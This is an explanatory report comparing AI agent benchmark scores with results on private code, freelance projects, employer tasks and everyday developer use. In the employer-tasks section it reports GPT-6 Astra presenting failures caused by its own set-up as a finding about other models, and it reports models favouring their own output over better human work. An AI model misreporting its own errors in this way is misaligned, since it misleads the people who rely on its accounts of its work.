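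SWE-bench Pro and a test based on paid work appear to draw on the same ability, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per model. Without extra assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the previous one, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The analysis also included human results and puzzles that people find easy and models find hard, which partly explains why one value was not enough.

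Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the deep case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because developers work on all of them.

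The difference matters for jobs that no developer has trained a model to do. Suppose a shipping company has its own unusual booking software. If the deep explanation is right, a model that does better on public benchmarks should learn this software better. If the contingent explanation is right, the model's high scores may come from training on web shops and Python projects, which gives much less reason to expect it to succeed with the booking software.

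Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' specialist models are stronger evidence, as they gained 40 points in their own training environments and almost none on average in others. But those were small models with narrow training. The improvements on Toolathlon and SWE-bench Multilingual suggest that at least some skill is shared, so both explanations are probably partly right. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, and checking whether the results still follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what developers have included in training.

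### Choosing among the leaders

A strong correlation across all models doesn't mean a benchmark can show which current model is best. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A company choosing an agent today compares only a few good, recent models.

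Statisticians call this problem restricted range. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of scores in the smaller group divided by the spread in the full group, then the correlation in the smaller group is:

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The formula assumes that results at work rise in a straight line with benchmark scores, with the same amount of scatter everywhere. Suppose that the correlation between them is 0.9 across all models, and that the leaders' scores are spread only 30% as widely (both figures are invented). The calculation then goes as follows:

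1. Across all models, benchmark scores account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in results at work. The other 19% comes from things the benchmark doesn't measure.
2. Among the leaders, the variation that comes with benchmark scores shrinks to 0.81 × 0.3², or about 0.07. The unexplained part is still 0.19.
3. The benchmark now accounts for 0.07 out of 0.26, or about 28% of the variation. The square root of this is the new correlation, about 0.53.

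The benchmark predicts job performance much less well among the leading models, even though neither the benchmark nor the job has changed. If benchmark and job results both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring model would also do better at work in about 86% of pairs drawn from all models. Among the leaders, that would fall to about 68%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The restriction may be even tighter. GPT-5 is 1.25 units above Claude 2.0 on Ho and colleagues' scale, but the ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of each other. That is roughly four months of progress, since the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year.

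The table gives an example from Xu and colleagues' results. It lists three closed models, which they use as frontier references, followed by two open Qwen models released in April and August 2026.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (April) | Qwen3.8-27B (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 44.9% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.7% | 77.8% | 44.0% | 63.3% | 73.8% |
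| SkillsBench | 51.7% | 50.2% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Claw-Eval | 60.3% | 70.4% | 57.8% | 55.8% | 69.2% |
| τ³-Banking | 28.5% | 20.3% | 23.7% | 10.7% | 33.7% |
| AutomationBench | 27.7% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 10.3% | 38.5% |
| VitaBench | 47.1% | 38.3% | 52.7% | 38.9% | 41.8% |

The newer Qwen model beats the older one on all seven benchmarks, so any of them would have been enough to choose between the two. The three closed models have similar averages, between 48.7% and 52.2%, but each of them leads on at least two benchmarks. A company that chose by SWE-bench Multilingual would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which comes last of the three on five of the other six. If the company wants an agent to repair code, that could still be the right choice. If it wants one to handle banking enquiries, the SWE-bench result would have led it to the weakest of the three. (Gemini's 44.0% is low enough that a poor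 match with the scaffold may be partly responsible.)

A benchmark can also look less predictive than it is when the models compared have similar scores. If a study of five leading models finds only a weak correlation between benchmark scores and results at work, the benchmark might still reliably separate those five from the models of two years earlier. With only five models, the correlation would also be very uncertain.

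## Results on private code and paid projects

Some tests come closer to real use than AgentBench, GAIA and SWE-bench do. They use code from private companies, projects that clients paid freelancers to do, or tasks from the test builders' own office. Agents score much lower on most of these tests. This may be because their skill doesn't carry over from the public benchmarks or because the work is harder, and the scores alone don't show which.

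### Private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. The 276 tasks in the commercial set come from 18 private codebases that Scale AI, the data company behind the benchmark, bought from startups. The remaining 858 tasks come from 12 other open-source projects, and Scale AI keeps them secret.

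Models are unlikely to have seen the startups' code in training, so the commercial set is a better stand-in for a company's own software. But most of the preparation was the same as for the public set. Engineers built working containers, and people rewrote the original notes into similarly detailed instructions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether a model can make a change when given plenty of detail, not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

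Two models have published scores on both sets.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |

Sonnet 4 leads GPT-5 by about seven tasks out of 731 on the public set, so the two models are effectively tied there. On the commercial set, GPT-5 leads by 6.6 points, which is about 2.4 standard errors and probably not due to chance.

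The size of the drop is less certain, because the two columns may come from different set-ups. The best early score on the public tasks was 23.3%, according to OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, so the scores above 40% probably come from later runs with looser limits. The public list also includes Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, while the commercial list has no model newer than August. If the commercial scores are from the early runs, the fair comparison is between the best early public score, 23.3%, and the best commercial score, Claude Opus 4.1's 17.8%, a gap of 5.5 points instead of the 26 to 34 in the table.

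A company that already uses a coding agent can build a test from its own developers' requests. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *REAP*. Their benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks. Each consists of a developer's exact prompt to Meta's coding assistant, the code change the developer then merged, and tests that fail without the change. The agent works in Meta's single giant repository with the company's internal tools.

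Developers assume a lot of inside knowledge in their requests. They mention internal systems by name without explaining them, or ask the agent to make a broken search filter work like the one in another file. Nearly half the tasks are in Hack, a programming language Meta developed, according to *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a summary of the study in the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter.

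Meta can't test agents on old snapshots of its repository, the way SWE-bench does with small projects, because its search services index only recent code and its old compilers expire after a month to a year. Jha and colleagues therefore take the current code, undo the one change that solves the task, and have the agent attempt it. Later changes to the code eventually make this impossible for any given task, so they have to rebuild the benchmark regularly.

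Harvest is still easier than everyday work in some respects. It includes only conversations with a single developer request, and the typical task has just one test that must go from failing to passing. Every task also comes from a conversation that led to merged code, so requests the assistant failed at completely are missing, which probably raises the scores.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 57.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly worse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the fewest, 42.9%. Jha and colleagues conclude that Harvest can separate models into tiers but can't rank the top three, whose results overlap from run to run. Those three also used tools differently. Shell commands made up 56% of Gemini's tool calls, while GPT-5.4 relied more on search.

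Jha and colleagues also compared two scaffolds. The advanced one had about three times as many tools, including some for navigating code and diagnosing errors, and it consistently beat the basic one. They also added context files, which are notes by Meta's developers on coding conventions and build systems. The notes raised the basic scaffold's score by 6.4 points, though runs took about 32% longer. The notes did not help the advanced scaffold and sometimes hurt it slightly, apparently because its tools already supplied the same information.

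The newsletter's headline finding is that a richer scaffold raised scores more than swapping models did. Jha and colleagues conclude only that better tools help and that context files make up for weak tools. The notes added 6.4 points, several times the gap between the top three models, so a company choosing among those three would probably gain more from improving its scaffold than from switching models. But 6.4 points is less than half the 15.3-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, so good notes wouldn't make up for using Haiku instead of Opus.

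Agents scored lower than at Meta on the private code in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a September benchmark that is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' similarly named RealSWE. Specific Labs licensed production code from several companies, including an events app with over 200,000 users and a service that processes bank statements. One task is to fix a billing system that has stopped charging tax:

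- Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some want an outside tax service to calculate it for each invoice, and some charge no tax at all.
- Exempt customers pay no tax, whichever method the business uses.
- If the tax service rejects an address, the system must report the problem but still issue the invoice.
- Once a customer has paid, the system must file the sale with the tax service under the invoice's number.

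The agent receives all this in one paragraph that names no files or functions. It can test its work against working imitations of the tax service and the ledger. Other tasks include tools such as Slack, email and Google Drive. Each model runs in a commercial scaffold, usually one made by the model's developer, as it would in most companies. But the agent still works in a prepared sandbox, and the people who made the request don't depend on the result.

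Of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in the most runs, 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in the fewest, 16.2%. Specific Labs ran each model eight times on each task, so each score is based on 80 runs but only ten different tasks. The margin of error around Fable 5.1's score would be about 11 points either way if it had the same chance of success on every task, and about 30 points if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Its lead over second-placed GPT-6 Astra is four runs out of 80.

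Specific Labs also sells in this market, and low scores for leading models help it argue that companies need tests on private code. Outsiders can't inspect that code, so they can't check whether the grader rejects good solutions the way OpenAI's reviewers checked SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

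In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The agent has to deliver a new 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several attempts. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and the work still wasn't professional quality.

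When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects.

Better models don't account for all of this rise. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* judges that the first tests probably understated what the models could do. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more help:

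- They worked in Claude Code or Codex CLI, with an added tool for controlling a desktop that had more than 30 professional applications.
- Each project could take up to 24 hours and, where necessary, use a powerful graphics processor.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.
- A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

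The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore came from both a better model and a better set-up. The latest jump is easier to credit to the model. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, less than half of Fable 5.2's score. Fable 5.2 also improved greatly on some visual and spatial tests in the same table, rising from 44.8% to 73.4% on chart reading and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics. These skills probably contributed, since many of the freelance projects involve design or 3D work.

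The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and compares them. The center adjusted the judge until its average matched the human average on four older set-ups, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It ranked the models almost as the human evaluators did (rank correlation 0.90), but its scores for the two newer models were two to three times too high.

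A bathroom redesign suggests why AI judges can miss flaws. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface detail. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software.

Even with human grading, the projects are tidier than much freelance work, because the agent starts with a complete brief and all the files, while real clients often change their minds after seeing a draft. Epoch AI points out that the tasks on such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would mean that people delegate more of the work, not that the profession runs without them. A client who gave Fable 5.2 all 240 projects would also have to work out which 141 fell short.

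### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

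Each task has a list of criteria that a colleague's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier criteria. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

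In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch AI's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

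The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than a mistake in its own set-up. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

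The faults in November were similar. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes them unreliable at checking their own work, which may be why a separate reviewer helped on the freelance projects.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. The score also covers only a few tasks from one employer, and a company with more routine work might be able to hand much more of it to models.

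### Whether the rankings agree

The clearest comparison between public and private code comes from six models tested on both Real-SWE and a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro's public set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks an audit had flagged. The repaired set has 642 tasks, including a "Hard" split of 51. Agents can't access the web during the test.

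| Model | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Hard split | Real-SWE | Same scaffold on both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% | 38.8% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 33.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 31.2% | No |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% | 28.8% | No |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 18.8% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% | 16.2% | Yes |

The public scores do not predict the level of Real-SWE scores, which are 60 to 79 points lower. They also predict the order of the models only weakly. The rank correlation with Real-SWE is 0.43 for the full public set and 0.60 for the Hard split. With only six models, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The public scores also lie within about 4 points of each other, and such a narrow range can weaken a correlation.

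The scaffold may explain some of the changes in rank. The three models that used the same scaffold on both benchmarks kept their relative order (Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol). The large changes were among models that switched from a plain research scaffold to a commercial one. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from last to third, and Kimi K3 fell from second to fifth.

A public score from the same field may also predict how models rank better than a general score does. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the index's software engineering section, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164, and it also leads on Real-SWE. But four runs out of 80 are weak evidence for this pattern.

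In Xu and colleagues' results, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 44.0% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual but were about a point apart on Meta's Harvest. Gemini had the lowest public score, so its Harvest result strengthens the suspicion that a poor match with the scaffold lowered that score.

The Remote Labor Index agrees with public benchmarks much better. Anthropic's table gives scores for four models:

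| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | AutomationBench (business workflows) | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 51.4% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% | 41.4% | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 56.3% |

The four models rank in the same order on FrontierCode and AutomationBench as on the freelance projects. On FrontierSWE, Opus 5.5 and Astra switch places, but their freelance results differ by only one project. A buyer could have picked the right model from any of these public scores but would have badly misjudged its lead. Fable 5.2 scored 8% higher than Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode and nearly twice as high on the freelance projects.

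Tests of realistic work don't always rank models the same way either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks that they made with 14 specialised data companies. The tasks came from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's test. The two tests cover different jobs, so both results may be right.

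### Harder tasks or skills that don't carry over

Difficulty alone can lower a score substantially. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of SWE-bench Pro V2 but only 58.8% of the Hard split, which comes from the same public projects. But the other five models in the comparison solved over 80% of the Hard split, so Real-SWE must be more demanding than those tasks, less like them, or both. Brief instructions probably explain only a small part of the drop on Real-SWE, since realistic wording lowered scores in Kim and colleagues' study by an average of 6.4 points.

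Private code doesn't by itself produce low scores. Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the tasks at Meta, which is 20 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified but between its January and February scores on SWE-rebench's new public problems. Meta's code was private and much of it was in a language that few other companies use, so much of the model's skill must have carried over. The tasks were moderate in size, with a median change of 39 lines, and selecting them from successful conversations probably made them easier.

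Agents can also score low on public code. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* presents CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks from real sessions between developers and agents in 61 public repositories. The best combination of model and scaffold solved 39.3% of them, almost the same as the best score on Real-SWE.

A change in ranking is more informative than a drop in scores. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, so raising the difficulty lowers every score without changing the order or breaking ties. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied on SWE-bench Pro's public set, so they should also have tied on the startups' tasks if those were merely harder. But GPT-5 solved over 50% more of those tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

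Sonnet 4's skill may have carried over less well to the commercial code, or memorization may have helped it more on the public code. The run limits are another possible cause. Deng and colleagues capped spending at $2 per task in one set of public runs. If they applied the same cap to the commercial set, it would have hurt Sonnet 4 more than GPT-5, because Sonnet 4's tokens cost more.

Researchers could separate these explanations by matching tasks in public and private code for size, clarity and the time they take people who are new to the project. None of these studies did so. Scale AI could run a related check with its 858 secret tasks, which mirror the public set but come from other projects. If agents did as well on those as on the public tasks, familiarity with the public projects would not explain much of their score. Deng and colleagues have kept that set for future analysis.

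Matching tasks by human working time may not be enough outside programming. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on work that had taken professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A company therefore can't predict an agent's success on such work from the hours a professional would bill.

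The cause of a low score affects what a company should do about it. If the work is too hard for current models, waiting for the next model may be enough, as it was for many freelance projects between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If an agent is capable but doesn't know the company's systems, better tools and written conventions can help now, as they did for the basic scaffold at Meta.

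## Results from agents in everyday use

In everyday use, people decide which tasks to give an agent, correct it as it works, and keep only the results they want. In tests, even those on private code and paid projects, someone else chooses the tasks. Most of the evidence on how well agents work in everyday use comes from programming, where researchers have run randomised trials and studied records of merged code.

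### Trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial dates from early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR. On average, the developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. The researchers measured the effect of AI as:

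S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Issues took 19% longer with AI (S = +19%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

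That result came from tools that are now long out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had left some tasks out of the trial. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many tasks where AI helps most, so AI probably saved more time than estimated. Lower pay also made recruitment harder, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble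 reporting how long each task took.

METR is now changing the design. It is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

Larger field experiments with earlier coding assistants gave more favourable results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three with 4,867 developers in total, who completed 26% more tasks with AI. Counting completed tasks is a less strict measure than timing tasks chosen in advance, because people can split the same work into more tasks.

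Surveys are even weaker evidence. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Why a capable agent can slow someone down

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was capable of some of the work in the first trial. On METR's own test tasks, it succeeded about half the time on jobs that take a person an hour. In METR's later test on issues that take slightly longer, drawn from two of the trial's projects, it passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, though none of the patches reviewed was ready to merge. The benchmark result was therefore a fairly good guide to performance on real issues when success meant passing the tests.

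For a developer, what matters is how the whole process compares with working alone:

time saved = time to do it alone − (instructing + waiting + reviewing + repairing)

METR's staff estimated that repairing these patches, including those that had failed the tests, would take 42 minutes each on average. Doing the job from scratch took about 78 minutes. The agent therefore saved time only if instructing it, waiting for it and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes in total. The estimates are rough, and the staff who made them could see the human solution, so a developer without it would probably need longer.

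Screen recordings from the trial show that, when using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

The developers' expertise also raised the standard the AI had to beat. The slowdown was greater on issues they knew well, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. A SWE-bench score doesn't depend on who would otherwise do the job, but the same agent could slow down a maintainer who already knows which line to change and save a newcomer an afternoon. Becker and colleagues expected larger benefits in unfamiliar code and small new projects, but they tested neither.

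### Merged code inside companies

Company records cover far more people than the trials do. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used data on engineers who adopted neither tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study.

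One engineer described needing five to ten clarifying prompts for a coding job, with a wait of 10 to 15 minutes each time. The engineer lost little time because they used the waits to review other people's code or attend meetings. In METR's first trial, this way of working would probably have counted as slow.

The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the 24% is less reliable than a result from a randomised trial. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that adopters were already speeding up. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

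More merged code also means more code to review and maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that the code is as good as before and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with him.

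These studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on coding assistants. A typical study uses five of them. They conclude that AI can support productivity, but the evidence doesn't justify a simple answer for every setting.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

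Public code repositories allow a more direct comparison between agents. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) present AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents. They compared the agents' acceptance rates with each other and with the rate for people's pull requests in the same projects. Each project had at least 500 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

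Other studies analyzed AIDev differently. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept only closed requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) averaged the rates across task types. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) adjusted for the repository and the period. The "decided" column below leaves out requests that were still open in Li and colleagues' data.

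| Author of the request | Li and colleagues, all | Li and colleagues, decided | Pinna and colleagues | *A Task-Level Evaluation* | *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 82.7% | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 83% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 71.9% | 66% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 67% | – |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 61.6% | – | – |
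| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% | 45% | 59.6% |

Li and colleagues contrast the agents' acceptance rates with the scores above 70% that the best systems then reached on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is a little unfair, since people didn't get all their pull requests merged either. Codex's overall rate was 85% of the human rate, and Copilot's was half of it. Maintainers also close requests for reasons that a benchmark doesn't test. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), an earlier study found that most rejected requests were abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other requests, or failed builds or tests.

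Acceptance rates also differed greatly by type of work. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that mostly adds features. For bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench, the rates were 83.0% for Codex, 80.4% for Cursor and 45.6% for Devin. But the study didn't control for differences between repositories, so a few strict projects could have lowered an agent's rate.

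Accepted pull requests may also have had little scrutiny. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2% of agents' requests and 75.3% of people's. Review of agents' requests may be becoming more common. In a different sample, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's requests.

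The data don't show whether the agents' order follows their SWE-bench scores. Li and colleagues identified requests mainly from branch names, bot accounts and standard credit lines. These identify the product but usually not the model behind it, and a product's benchmark score can change whenever its developer changes the model. The order also depends on how researchers select the requests. Claude Code ranks first, second or third in the table, and Copilot's rate ranges from 38.2% to 68.0%.

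### When users lost a higher-scoring model

One recent study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), connects benchmark scores to everyday work. It uses a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances much as a researcher would in a trial. The event was a US export control directive that forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July.

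Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days. During the suspension, most of their requests that specified a model listed Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. A comparison group of 8,908 developers used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. To estimate the effect of access to Fable 5, Hua compared how the two groups' merge rates changed over time (difference-in-differences).

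Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also compared the same developers before and after five other Claude upgrades. Where both models had SWE-bench Pro scores, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher. After these upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2).

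However, merge rates had little room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, the developers in the suspension study already merged 92.7% of their requests within a week. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 failed 35% fewer tasks than Opus 4.8. If it had also reduced unmerged requests by 35%, the merge rate would have risen by only 2.6 points. Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, and adjusting for its actual use lowers the expected gain to 1.4 points, which equals Hua's estimate. The suspension result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with Fable 5 reducing unmerged requests by the full 35% when developers used it.

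The upgrades are stronger evidence against such a gain. The same reduction in failures would have raised merge rates by nearly 2 points, well above the interval's upper limit of 0.2. But developers who didn't switch models also merged slightly less after the releases. Subtracting their change widens the interval to between −3.1 and +0.9, and giving each developer equal weight widens it further, to between −2.5 and +2.5.

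Merging is also a weak test of quality in this sample. Of the requests Hua checked, 95% were merged by the people who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have needed fewer corrections to produce the same merged change, which the merge rate wouldn't show. Developers who switched models merged 2.4% more requests per week after upgrades, relative to those who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A gain that an employer would notice is therefore still possible.

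Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do. The requests' descriptions didn't get longer after an upgrade, and the share of new features didn't rise. If this is right, a real benchmark gain on hard problems may make little difference until people give agents harder problems.

The study also shows that ranking models by merge rate can mislead. On seven days in July and August, people merged 91.7% of requests naming Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, so the model with the lower benchmark score looked better. When Hua compared requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

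### Agents outside programming

There is much less field evidence on web research of the kind GAIA tests, or on the database, knowledge-graph and shopping tasks in AgentBench. The closest source is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, collecting data on 86 systems in production or pilot use. The most common fields were technology, finance and corporate services.

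These systems get much less freedom than agents do in most benchmarks. In the survey, 68% of systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. A SWE-bench agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at its work. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the plan.

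In the survey, 74% of systems rely on human evaluation, often by an expert who approves the agent's suggestion before it takes effect. Some teams give the agent read-only access to their systems. Reliability is still developers' main difficulty, which fits the uneven results of repeated benchmark runs.

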